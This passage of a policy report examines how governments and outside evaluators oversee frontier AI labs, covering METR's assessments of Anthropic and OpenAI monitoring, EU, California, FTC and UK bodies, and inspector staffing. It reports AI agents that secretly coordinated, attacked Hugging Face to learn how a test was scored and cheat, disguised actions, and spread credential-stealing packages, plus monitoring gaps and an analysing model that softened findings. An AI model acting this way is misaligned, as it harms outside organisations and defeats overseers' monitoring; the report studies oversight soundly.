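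| Missing or left out | Part of the monitoring and security systems | The main model involved; direct access to infrastructure data; OpenAI's repairs | Changes that OpenAI was already making |
| Publication | A 26-page report went to Anthropic, and some METR staff saw a redacted version; METR published more detail in May | OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms | A 61-page report went to OpenAI; METR published an account in October |
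| What the company changed | Fixed some weaknesses, one within 24 hours | Later extended its monitoring to more training and tests | Says it has fixed every weakness in its production safeguards |

Altogether this was about 13 person-weeks of work, less than a tenth of what a dozen examiners put into a twelve-week bank examination.

METR's David Rein found several previously unknown weaknesses at Anthropic and concluded that the company's monitoring would very likely catch some, but not all, attacks by a badly misbehaving model. None of the weaknesses severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's published risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic therefore got some outside support for its claims and a list of problems to fix.

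Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that Rein and Adam Kaufman of Redwood found more weaknesses at OpenAI and estimated that only 75% to 94% of the agent traffic from its stronger models was eligible for monitoring. OpenAI had reported that monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic. The two figures probably count different traffic, so inspectors should ask which traffic such a percentage is based on.

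METR published its account ten weeks after the exercise ended. The test covered the system as it stood on 21 July, so it can't confirm OpenAI's later claim that it monitors every reinforcement learning run.

### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

In July, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a hacking test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have attacked it mainly to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat.

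OpenAI decided what the investigators could examine. They had seven questions to answer about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July, although agents had been using improvised message boards since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The agreement excluded three questions that an enforcer would probably have started with: how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the break-in had spread, and whether the planned repairs were adequate.

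On the first visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts (records of each agent's actions and reasoning), which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A search like that can miss agents that took part but left none of the expected signs. In a draft report, METR pointed out the gaps in this evidence. OpenAI then invited the team back and supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board.

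The investigators then tested whether this larger set was complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages, though many transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity.

In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had disguised some of their actions, apparently as small experiments. The investigators found no large-scale tampering, but they couldn't rule it out. Ranbaxy falsified its own records, but at an AI lab the models under investigation may also be able to alter the evidence without anyone at the company knowing.

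OpenAI also limited the public report to thirty passages of the agents' reasoning, while the private version quoted more than 100. METR stated at the top of the public report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted. This helps, but readers have to trust METR's judgement of what was important.

METR accepted no payment, apart from free use of OpenAI's models for the work. But it admitted that its staff knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced some judgement calls in drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions. It risks losing the access it needs for this kind of work, much as Gujarat's auditors risked losing a client if they were too honest.

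### Engineering skill and knowledge of the company

The transcripts didn't record when each action took place, and OpenAI said it lacked the time and computing to reconstruct the times. The investigators built a method for estimating them and checked it against exact times that OpenAI had retrieved for 20 actions. A lawyer or a general auditor would probably have had to work without such estimates.

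Even strong engineers needed time to understand the evidence. One name kept appearing in the agents' messages, and the investigators first took it for a project phase. On their third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the cheating. If the inquiry had ended after two days, as planned, they might have been wrong about who was in charge.

Rein had a similar experience at Anthropic. He thought many of the weaknesses there would be easy to guess, but many others would be very hard to spot without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. An inspector new to a company would tend to find the easy ones.

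Few people have this combination of skills. Five people carried out all three exercises, and Rein took part in two of them.

### Using AI to read the logs

Most of the transcripts in the Hugging Face inquiry ran to many millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Even at two million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would contain about two billion words, which would take one person about 65 years to read full time. The investigators had six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model.

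The inspectors used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI supplied free. A state that had to buy it would spend the equivalent of 40% of the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 before it paid any staff. If it accepted free computing instead, it would depend on the company it was investigating.

The AI agents made mistakes that people probably wouldn't have made. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, far more than the investigators could check.

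The investigators' AI agents also tended to side with the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description. The AI's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another AI agent to review the episode, it suggested the summary might have been too harsh.

About 5% of the agents in the attack were running GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model was partly analyzing its own actions. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but wasn't confident that it would have caught them. Inspectors could use another developer's model, but then OpenAI would have to give a competitor's product access to its secrets. A model with freely available weights, running on OpenAI's own computers, would avoid that problem. People could also read a random sample of transcripts before they see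 the AI's summaries.

A test from the Anthropic exercise gives some idea of what human specialists add. Rein asked models to sort 32 ideas for getting around the company's controls into good and bad ones. The best model got 59% right, a score that coin tosses would match or beat about one time in five. A human specialist got about 90% right on 12 of the ideas. That score may partly reflect specialists thinking alike, since a person had also decided which ideas were good. Models have also improved a lot since March, so the gap may be smaller now. An inspector could run a similar test before deciding how much work to hand over to models.

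### Seven choices in designing an assessment

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls on AI companies to turn these pilots into normal practice. In an embedded assessment, outsiders get employee-like access to a company's systems, staff and documents. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed to hosting a team with ongoing access, including desks, company laptops and permissions like those of internal risk staff. OpenAI's Sam Altman has also promised employee-like access.

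The table lists the seven questions that Charnock and colleagues think a company and its assessors should settle in advance.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What should they examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; limits on what those agents can do; model alignment | All of these, as a minimum |
| How should they gather information? | Systems, staff and documents | All of these, with the same access as the company's own risk staff; the company explains any refusal |
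| How long should it last? | A fixed period; until the work is done; continuously | Continuously |
| When should it happen? | When the company chooses; on a schedule; after a trigger such as an incident; unannounced | Continuous work, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms should apply? | Access rights, security rules, independence and legal protection | Agree on all of these beforehand; no payment may depend on the findings |
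| What should the public learn? | Nothing; that the assessment happened; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months, which the company can redact only on narrow grounds |
| Who hears about serious problems? | No set procedure; a senior safety employee; the board or a similar body; a government body | A named senior employee, then the board; government as a later step |

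The case for continuous assessment is that findings soon go out of date because a lab's systems change so quickly. Assessors who stay at a lab can learn its systems, notice changes and check repairs. But they may also grow too comfortable, as FDA investigators who kept returning to the same device plants may have done. Charnock et al. suggest having the assessors' colleagues elsewhere review the findings periodically. The recall data from the device plants suggest going further and sending a colleague to do a separate inspection, but that would be hard while so few people can do the work.

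Under SB 53, companies by default send California a summary of internal risk every quarter. Quarterly reports from outsiders would also let officials compare the two for the same period.

Companies have reason to hesitate, because outsiders might overhear trade secrets or take what they learn to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues propose giving outsiders company laptops, restricting what they take off site, and making them wait before joining a rival. With strict enough rules, an outsider could be less of a risk than an employee, who may be free to join a competitor straight away.

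Legal exposure is harder to deal with. A court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a candid report on an AI lab could also become evidence against the lab. An attorney general would welcome that, but the lab's lawyers might advise against commissioning the report.

One way to reassure companies is an exit clause, which lets them block publication as long as the public still learns that the assessment took place. If companies blocked every bad report, readers might learn to treat a missing report as a bad sign. Charnock and colleagues discuss this option but conclude that companies should not be able to block findings.

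### Reviews of compliance with a framework

In 2025, Homewood and colleagues proposed a narrower third-party compliance review, in which an outsider checks whether a company is following its own safety framework. This is closer to what SB 53 makes enforceable, and Illinois will require a yearly audit of this kind from 2028. The auditors that companies are due to hire under the White House accord could also do these reviews.

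A compliance review gives the reviewer definite criteria, so it requires fewer open-ended judgements than an embedded assessment. But a reviewer who checked only whether the lab followed its framework might overlook a serious danger that the framework doesn't mention. Embedded assessors could report that danger, but an attorney general might have no broken promise to act on. A state would therefore benefit from both kinds of report.

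Both also depend on what employees are willing to say. Charnock and colleagues, drawing on Homewood and colleagues, note that staff may hold back because of legal worries or pressure from the organisation. But in informal conversation they may mention concerns they have never raised with management. A good interviewer might therefore learn things they could not find in any log.

### Access by invitation

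Neither METR nor Redwood could compel a company to hand anything over. When the investigators at OpenAI asked for more transcripts, the company agreed, which greatly improved the inquiry. But they could not query the model that made up about 95% of the attackers, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. The company said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This may have been a sensible precaution, but an official with legal powers could still have demanded supervised access, as the European Commission can when it evaluates a model.

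Relying on invitations also affects which companies get inspected, and when. Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may be more willing to host an assessment when they expect a good result. Agreeing also exposes a company to legal and reputational risks that it could avoid by refusing. The three exercises covered only two companies, and both were willing.

Outsiders have little recourse if a company ignores what they find. Anthropic acted quickly on some of Rein's findings, but METR's public account describes no procedure for what would have happened if the company had refused. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses in its production safeguards, but METR had not evaluated the fixes when Claims Journal reported this in October. TD Bank told its supervisors for years that repairs were under way and never finished them, but those supervisors had the authority to go back and check. METR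 would need another invitation to do so.

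## The present AI oversight bodies and what they have done

Public bodies with legal powers can return to a lab uninvited, but most lack engineers like those who ran METR's inquiries. The European Union's AI Office has some legal powers and some engineers. California's attorney general and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand documents and bring cases, but they work mainly through lawyers. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has many specialists but no law to enforce.

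### Who works at the EU AI Office

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of the European Commission's AI Office, told a member of the European Parliament in 2026 that it had more than 140 staff. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, reports that over 40 of them were in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave a figure of 36 in late July. A few people may have left, or the two figures may cover different groups.

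Roughly three in ten of the Office's staff therefore work on the safety of advanced models. The European Commission lists six units in the Office, some of which promote European AI rather than regulate it. The Regulation and Compliance unit enforces the AI Act but also writes guidelines and codes, so even an exact headcount would not show how many people work on enforcement.

Forty people would make about three teams the size of a large bank examination team. If they did nothing else, they could complete about a dozen twelve-week examinations a year, or two for each company that signed the White House accord. But they also have to build tests and watch many other developers, including Chinese ones.

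Britain built a bigger team sooner. Most of the figures below come from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (autumn 2025).

| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 140 (2026) | About 250 (August 2025) |
| Specialists | Over 40 in the safety unit, most of them technical (2026) | About 90 technical staff (August 2025) |
| Funding | €46.5 million | £100 million at the start |
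| Pay | $55,000 to $120,000 in adverts, lightly taxed | Above normal civil service rates |
| Who can apply | EU citizens | Nearly all nationalities, for many technical roles |
| Legal powers over developers | Yes | None |

The top EU salary in those job adverts is well below the $191,900 that the FDA pays its most senior drug investigators, though the low tax narrows the gap. Technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn seven figures. Transformer also reported that hiring took several months and that some candidates accepted other jobs in the meantime. At least two people left the Office for AISI in 2025.

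The Office had more than 125 staff that autumn and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, for a total of about 160. Judging by Virkkunen's later figure, it either hired fewer people than planned or lost many staff. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty the following autumn. By August 2026 the Office had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist.

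The EU's AI Office is due to get more staff, but the planned increases are hard to add up because they probably overlap. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, reported a plan for 53 more people. McNeil (July 2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reported an expansion of 38. The European Commission (2026), in *Job opportunities within the AI Office*, expects about 40 enforcement hires during 2027, if the budget allows.

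Many of the new staff may work on something other than catastrophic risk. The Office now oversees chatbots and other products that a company builds on its own model, and its duties include rules on labelling deepfakes. An announcement of 40 enforcement staff could therefore mean that far fewer than 40 people inspect frontier developers. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models alone by 2030.

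### What the Office's job adverts ask for

In the call for 2027, the Office seeks technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals to work together in case teams. This mix of roles shows what the Office thinks enforcement involves, and it fits the six steps of enforcement.

The technology specialists would build tests, run evaluations and investigate possible breaches. The European Commission lists ten kinds of specialist it would like to hire, including people who have tested models for dangerous capabilities, security experts, and engineers who know the chips and data centres used for training. Only one of the ten is an auditor. Experience of regulatory enforcement is an advantage for technology specialists but not a requirement, whereas legal officers must already have worked on compliance monitoring, audits or investigations. This seems a sensible way to recruit,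 because good engineers who have also been inspectors are very rare, but someone then has to teach the engineers how to question a reluctant company.

The operations specialists may be the most useful. They would track what each company has promised to send, follow up, and flag inconsistencies and missed deadlines. TD Bank promised new monitoring for years and never delivered it. A supervisor tracking those promises might have asked for a demonstration by the second year.

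The contracts are less encouraging. The first lasts one year, and extensions can bring the total to six. A separate European Commission (2026) advert for a legal officer adds a nine-month probation, which would take up three-quarters of the first contract. Someone who took as long to train as an American bank examiner would have less than one of the six years left after training, and an AI company could then offer them a job at several times the salary.

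The legal officer in the same advert would combine enforcement with drafting, helping the Office investigate breaches and contributing to guidelines, codes of practice and secondary legislation. This could make the rules easier to enforce, because the officer may have recently tried to apply existing guidelines before writing new ones. But a deadline for a new code could also pull the officer off an investigation.

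In another advert that summer, the European Commission (2026) sought an administrative assistant for the Office who might help to recruit its enforcement staff.

### The EU's first four months of enforcement

The Office's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. By then it had opened confidential channels for complaints and for whistleblowers at AI companies, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A panel of 60 independent experts, who can help with evaluations, had just held its first meeting. A procedural regulation came into force on 10 August. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* explains that the regulation covers how companies must give access to a model, how the Commission picks outside experts, and how a company can see the file and answer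 the case against it before any fine.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were not so simple. Companies whose models pose systemic risk got additional questions. Mätzler, whose firm represents some AI developers in Europe, found the Office very cooperative until August. It now expected companies to have their documents ready, which is a step up the enforcement pyramid.

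Christoph had recommended an early round of requests, partly to expose gaps before they became accepted practice. The August requests come close to following that advice. They are also the nearest any government has come to routinely supervising AI developers, although a company can answer a questionnaire without letting anyone see its systems.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported a more pointed inquiry: the Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their agents hacked outside organisations. Virkkunen said the questions covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. The Office had decided the documents the companies volunteered were not enough. Unlike METR, the Office can fine a company that refuses to supply more.

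Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* sets out two problems. First, the Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, but this seems to mean physical property, and none was damaged at Hugging Face. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they do not bind courts. Second, the Act applies mainly to models on the European market, and OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the hacking. LawAI thinks the Act covers the incident anyway, because agents running a model that OpenAI did release also took part.

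These doubts affect which incidents the Office hears about. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the Office, but not an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. An enforcer that relies on companies to decide what counts as serious will miss incidents they exclude by reading the term narrowly, so the whistleblower channel may matter more than the reporting duty.

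The Office has not fined an AI company yet, but after four months it is too early to conclude much from that. When the Commission began enforcing its rules for large online platforms in 2023, it opened several cases in the early months, and none led to a fine within the first year. That team was also larger and had years of experience in competition cases. Christoph notes that a company could instead offer commitments to reduce a risk, which the Commission could make legally binding. Such commitments would be much easier to enforce than most safety frameworks if the Commission insisted on precise wording.

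### California's attorney general and emergency office

California moved faster. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the state had opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026) reports that the state sued OpenAI in the Superior Court in San Francisco on 16 November.

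The California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and of creating a public nuisance, a centuries-old legal doctrine about conduct that harms the community. The public nuisance claim helps the state because it does not depend on SB 53's narrow definition of a safety incident.

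The office's speed is impressive, but it is weak evidence that the office could find a hidden breach, because OpenAI had announced the attack itself in July and METR had since investigated it. The lawyers started with OpenAI's own disclosure and had to decide what it meant in law. They would have no such disclosure if a lab quietly skipped a biology test. If the case goes to trial, they will also face a technical dispute, since OpenAI can call the engineers who built its monitoring to testify that it was adequate for its time.

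Safety frameworks also compete with other AI cases for the office's attention. In November, Bonta joined a coalition of 42 attorneys general opposing the sale of private chats by the bankrupt companion service Character.AI. *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, says the sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Such a case requires lawyers who know privacy and bankruptcy but no model testing, so an office with few engineers will find it easier than a case about a safety framework.

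The state's other body, the Office of Emergency Services, receives the incident reports under SB 53 but can do little with them. As LawAI explains, a report needs only the incident's date, the reason it qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and a "short and plain" description. SB 53 does not authorise the office to demand a follow-up or a technical investigation, or to warn other labs if one reports a flaw they probably share. The office also receives summaries of companies' assessments of risk from internal use, but these cover less if the company assesses less.

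The public does not know whether OpenAI's internal model was trained with enough computing power to count as a frontier model under SB 53. State officials would need the training records, and the skill to check the computing total, before deciding whether OpenAI had to report anything.

An executive order from the governor directs state agencies to recommend changes to the law, including a wider definition of an incident that would cover a model's escape from control. LawAI wants the legislature to go further and let the Office of Emergency Services compel records and testimony, direct a company to investigate particular questions, and examine its systems with outside experts. The office would then inspect companies as well as receive reports, and it would need very different staff to do so.

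### The FTC's investigation

Federal officials have also begun to act, even though the White House accord relies on self-policing. On 30 September, the day after six companies signed the accord, Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the FTC was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The commission confirmed in October that it had sent both companies subpoenas, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

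Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, cites a person familiar with the demands, who said that each runs to more than 50 pages and asks for documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC enforces consumer protection law, so it probably wants the marketing materials to compare what the companies told customers with what their records show. Making that comparison is close to enforcing a safety commitment, because it would catch a company that advertised monitoring it did not have. However, a company that promised nothing would be safer from a charge of deception.

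The commission also planned to send demands to outside AI organisations and to make executives testify. Axios reported later in October that the commission had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. If the outside organisations include groups such as METR, the commission could obtain the unredacted reports that only the labs have seen in full, which would give it engineers' findings without having to employ them. Labs might respond by inviting in fewer outside engineers.

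The investigation had produced no fine or settlement by early December. If it ends in a settlement, the FTC has more experience than most agencies in enforcing one. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over alleged breaches of a 2012 privacy order. But since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the commissioners at will. A president who prefers self-policing could therefore end the case without changing any rule.

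### Bodies that cannot compel a lab

AISI shows what a government can do with skilled staff but no enforcement powers. Its early recruits included Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. Ian Hogarth, its chair, told Transformer that it could act like "great startups within government" because it was free of much of the usual bureaucracy. Critics of the EU's slow hiring often compare the EU with AISI, but AISI had an easier task. It does not have to build cases that would survive in court, and companies may be more willing to talk to people who cannot fine them. The drawback is that AISI, like METR, sees only what companies agree to show it.

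The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, is in a similar position. Under its former name, the US AI Safety Institute, it signed voluntary agreements in 2024 to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The White House task force has set deadlines for the companies that signed the accord, but it can only put political pressure on a company that misses them.

New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services has no enforcement record because the law it will enforce does not apply yet. The department's bank examiners could teach the office's staff how to follow up on a finding, but not how to read a training log.

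### Whether AI governance has too many drafters

This evidence suggests, but does not establish, that AI governance employs far more people to write rules than to enforce them. Establishing it would require counting jobs by function across governments, companies and nonprofits. That would be difficult because it is hard to tell from a job title which kind of work someone does, and some jobs, such as the AI Office's legal officer, involve both.

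*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a review of 24 countries, offers indirect evidence about AI oversight bodies. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led the work for a committee of the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in China. They scored each country's preparations on 22 indicators, using public information up to the end of August 2026. Most countries were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical evaluation and in verification, compliance and accountability. Fewer than 30% (at most seven countries) had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

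This fits the claim that drafting has outpaced enforcement, but it also fits other explanations. A government can create an office in a few months, while good tests and experienced inspectors take years to develop, so any young field might look like this. Most of the 24 countries probably have few or no frontier developers to inspect. Qiao and colleagues measured publicly visible arrangements, not people's daily work.

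Going by the headcounts, the imbalance seems slightly different. The field has quite a few people who could judge technical evidence, but hardly any of them work for a body that can demand it. Many of AISI's specialists test models, which is neither drafting nor enforcement, and METR's staff do much the same.

### The six steps compared

The entries below are inferences from each body's powers and its record up to early December 2026.

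| Body | 1. Make the rule testable | 2. Choose where to look | 3. Obtain evidence | 4. Judge it | 5. Respond | 6. Check the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Guidelines and a code, with disputed definitions | Any developer on the EU market | Has demanded information; can demand access to models | Over 40 safety staff | Fines, restrictions and recalls; no fine yet | Has the power |
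| California attorney general | Argues over meaning in court | Suspected breaches | Subpoenas, then disclosure in court | Lawyers, who can hire experts | Lawsuit | Through a court order, if it wins |
| California Office of Emergency Services | No | No | Short reports from companies | Can only read the reports | No | No |
| FTC | Compares claims with practice | Suspected deception or unfairness | Demands for documents and testimony | Lawyers, who can hire experts | Settlement or lawsuit | Through a settlement or court order |
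| New York's office | From January 2027 | From January 2027 | From January 2027 | From January 2027 | With the attorney general | From January 2027 |
| UK AISI | Designs tests, not legal duties | Models that companies share | By agreement | About 90 technical staff in 2025 | Advice | By agreement |
| CAISI | Designs tests, not legal duties | Models that companies share | By agreement | Technical staff | Advice | By agreement |
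| White House task force | Has agreed deadlines | Six companies | Relies on the companies | Can see whether a deadline passed | Political pressure | At regular meetings |

Only the AI Office has the legal power to take all six steps on its own. So far it has taken the middle steps, choosing companies and asking them for information. It has not publicly compared a lab's internal records with the lab's own framework or gone back to test a repair, and neither has any other government.

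The United States also lacks routine inspection. The attorney general and the FTC start from a suspicion, usually raised by a company's own announcement, a journalist or a whistleblower. Neither has a programme for picking a hundred training runs at random to check whether the monitor was on. The AI Act lets European officials share some of what they learn with American officials, which might give state lawyers evidence that the state's own engineers could not have found.

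Checking the repairs OpenAI says it made after Rein and Kaufman's exercise would be a good test of these arrangements. The AI Office could ask for proof, but OpenAI might reply that its monitoring of unreleased models is outside the Act. California could seek the records through its lawsuit, on the court's schedule, and would then have to hire someone to read them. AISI probably has people who could tell within weeks whether the repairs work, if OpenAI gave them access.

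## How an AI safety oversight body could be staffed

A government that wanted one body to have both skilled engineers and legal powers would have to decide who employs the inspectors, because whoever can hire, pay and dismiss them has some influence over what they report.

### Four ways to employ inspectors

| Model | Employer | Who pays | Who can dismiss them | What they can compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
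| Public supervisors, as at banks | A government agency | Usually the supervised companies, through compulsory fees | The agency | Documents, interviews and, through the agency, changes in practice |
| Resident inspectors, as at nuclear plants | A government agency | Mostly the plant owners, through compulsory fees | The agency | Immediate access to the plant; the agency can order a shutdown |
| Accredited private auditors | An audit firm | The company under audit | The company can change firms; an accreditor can disqualify one | Whatever the contract or an audit law allows |
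| Evaluators inside labs, with government backing | A nonprofit or private firm, perhaps with a government licence | Undecided | The company at present; a law could give the government a say | Nothing at present; under a law, access much like an employee's |

### Supervisors and resident inspectors

Wills argues in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* that governments should oversee AI developers much as they oversee banks. A law would forbid companies from training a model with more than a certain amount of computing power unless they accepted supervision. Supervisors could then read internal documents, observe meetings and interview staff. At first they might mostly pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious danger, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in an extreme case, revoke the company's licence.

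Such broad discretion could lead to arbitrary decisions. A supervisor might block one company's model and approve a rival's similar one, and companies might not know in advance how to comply. Wills accepts that this is a real drawback. His longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), sets three conditions for using supervision: no other form of regulation can meet the goal, the goal outweighs the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve it. He thinks frontier AI meets all three. The last condition seems the least certain, because it depends on whether an agency can hire people who understand the models.

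Governments without supervisors can act arbitrarily too. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable because of a vulnerability. LawAI objects that the government seemed to be caught by surprise, relied on powers not designed for frontier AI, and gave the company no due process, though it takes no side on whether the controls were wise. A permanent team with access to the company might have heard about the vulnerability earlier and asked the company to fix it.

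An agency that knew the security arrangements of six labs would also attract spies, and its computers might be easier to break into than the labs' own. It could reduce the risk by examining the most sensitive material at the labs' offices and never taking copies of model weights.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives its resident inspectors offices at the power plants they oversee, where they may need to look at a valve or watch a shift change. Most of the evidence at an AI lab is digital, so inspectors could do much of their work elsewhere. In banking, the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency stations examiners inside the largest American banks, while British supervisors mostly work from their own offices. Working at a lab would still help inspectors hear worries that staff raise informally, but daily contact could also lead them to see problems from the company's side.

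### Auditors and evaluators from outside government

Private auditors could probably start soonest, since audit firms already have staff, methods and professional standards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the White House accord has a serious gap because it does not define who is qualified to assess a lab, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two labs could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business relationships and independent reviews of the auditors' work. Her criticism of the accord is right, although she runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI audits and could gain business from stricter accreditation.

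Accreditation can establish that an auditor is competent, but it doesn't remove the auditor's reason to please the client. Gujarat's auditors also had to be certified, and they became much more honest only after researchers changed who chose them, who paid them and who checked their readings. The problem could be worse with AI labs because there are few of them. An audit firm that upset one of six possible clients would risk losing a sixth of its market, and the other five would hear about it.

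The small number of labs also weakens the usual argument for private auditors, that a government could never inspect everyone itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposed framework that would rely on private assessors. It points out that a private assessment industry would have to be built from scratch, and that with roughly five frontier labs, government assessments could be faster and more independent.

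Placing evaluators inside labs is the newest of the four staffing models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier developer, not only Anthropic, should host a team from an organisation such as METR. The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess models' alignment during and after training. He compared the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks.

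In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) rejects the comparison with bank supervisors, arguing that they have an effect only when serious government penalties back them up. This is a strong objection to purely voluntary access, since METR can't make a company fix the problems it finds.

Amodei's later proposals answer part of this objection. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Amodei now wants the law to require employee-like access at all frontier companies. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release through a "well-defined administrative process". Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that embedded evaluators have already begun work at Anthropic.

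His outline would still need to settle who chooses and pays the evaluators. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls on governments and industry together to set standards for evaluators and ensure they are funded. If each lab picked its own evaluators from a list, they would have much the same reason to be lenient as auditors do. A government could avoid this by assigning evaluators to labs, paying them from a central fund and requiring them to report serious findings directly to officials. The evaluators would then differ from public supervisors mainly in their employment contracts, which might be the attraction, since a nonprofit can hire faster and pay more than a civil service.

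Any American version needs a law. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have said AI will be a priority. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass.

### How many people it would take

An oversight body with too few staff may be unable to use its formal powers. Under the framework that the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed, CAISI would have to evaluate every frontier model before release, but it could not block a release, and a company could proceed if CAISI missed a deadline. An understaffed CAISI would therefore delay companies without stopping dangerous releases.

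Bank supervision offers a starting point for estimating how many people an AI safety oversight body would need. In 2014, the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the eight largest American bank holding companies. At that ratio, overseeing the six companies that signed the White House accord would take 90 to 120 people. In October 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Tarullo cites, the Federal Reserve announced that it would cut its supervision staff by 30%. Applying the same cut to the 2014 teams would lower the estimate to 63 to 84 people. But the cut reflects the Federal Reserve leaders' preference for lighter supervision, and nobody has shown that the smaller number is enough.

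A team of 18 for one lab might consist of:

- one leader, who deals with the company's board and senior managers;
- four specialists in testing models for dangerous abilities and misalignment;
- three engineers who understand training systems and their logs;
- two security engineers;
- three investigators, who interview staff and follow up tips;
- two auditors, who draw samples and check the company's internal controls;
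- two case managers, who track what the company has promised and arrange new tests of its repairs;
- one lawyer.

Six such teams would have 108 people, half of them technical specialists. They would also need 45 shared staff, including litigators, people who build testing tools and a group that repeats some of the teams' work, for a total of 153 people.

This may be too many, because labs have less to oversee than large banks. JPMorgan Chase had about $4 trillion in assets in 2024 and sells everything from home loans to derivatives, while a lab has a few important models and the systems that train and run them. Nvidia mainly makes chips, so it may not need a full team. Overseeing five companies at the Federal Reserve's ratio would take 75 to 100 people.

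Other differences suggest that this number of staff is too low. The Federal Reserve's teams shared the supervision of big banks with examiners from the OCC and other agencies, and they could draw on the Federal Reserve's economists and market specialists. They measured banks against ratios that the industry had agreed on, while an AI team would have to develop many of its own tests. Labs also change their systems faster than banks do.

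Another way to check the estimate is to add up the work. The table shows a plausible year at one lab.

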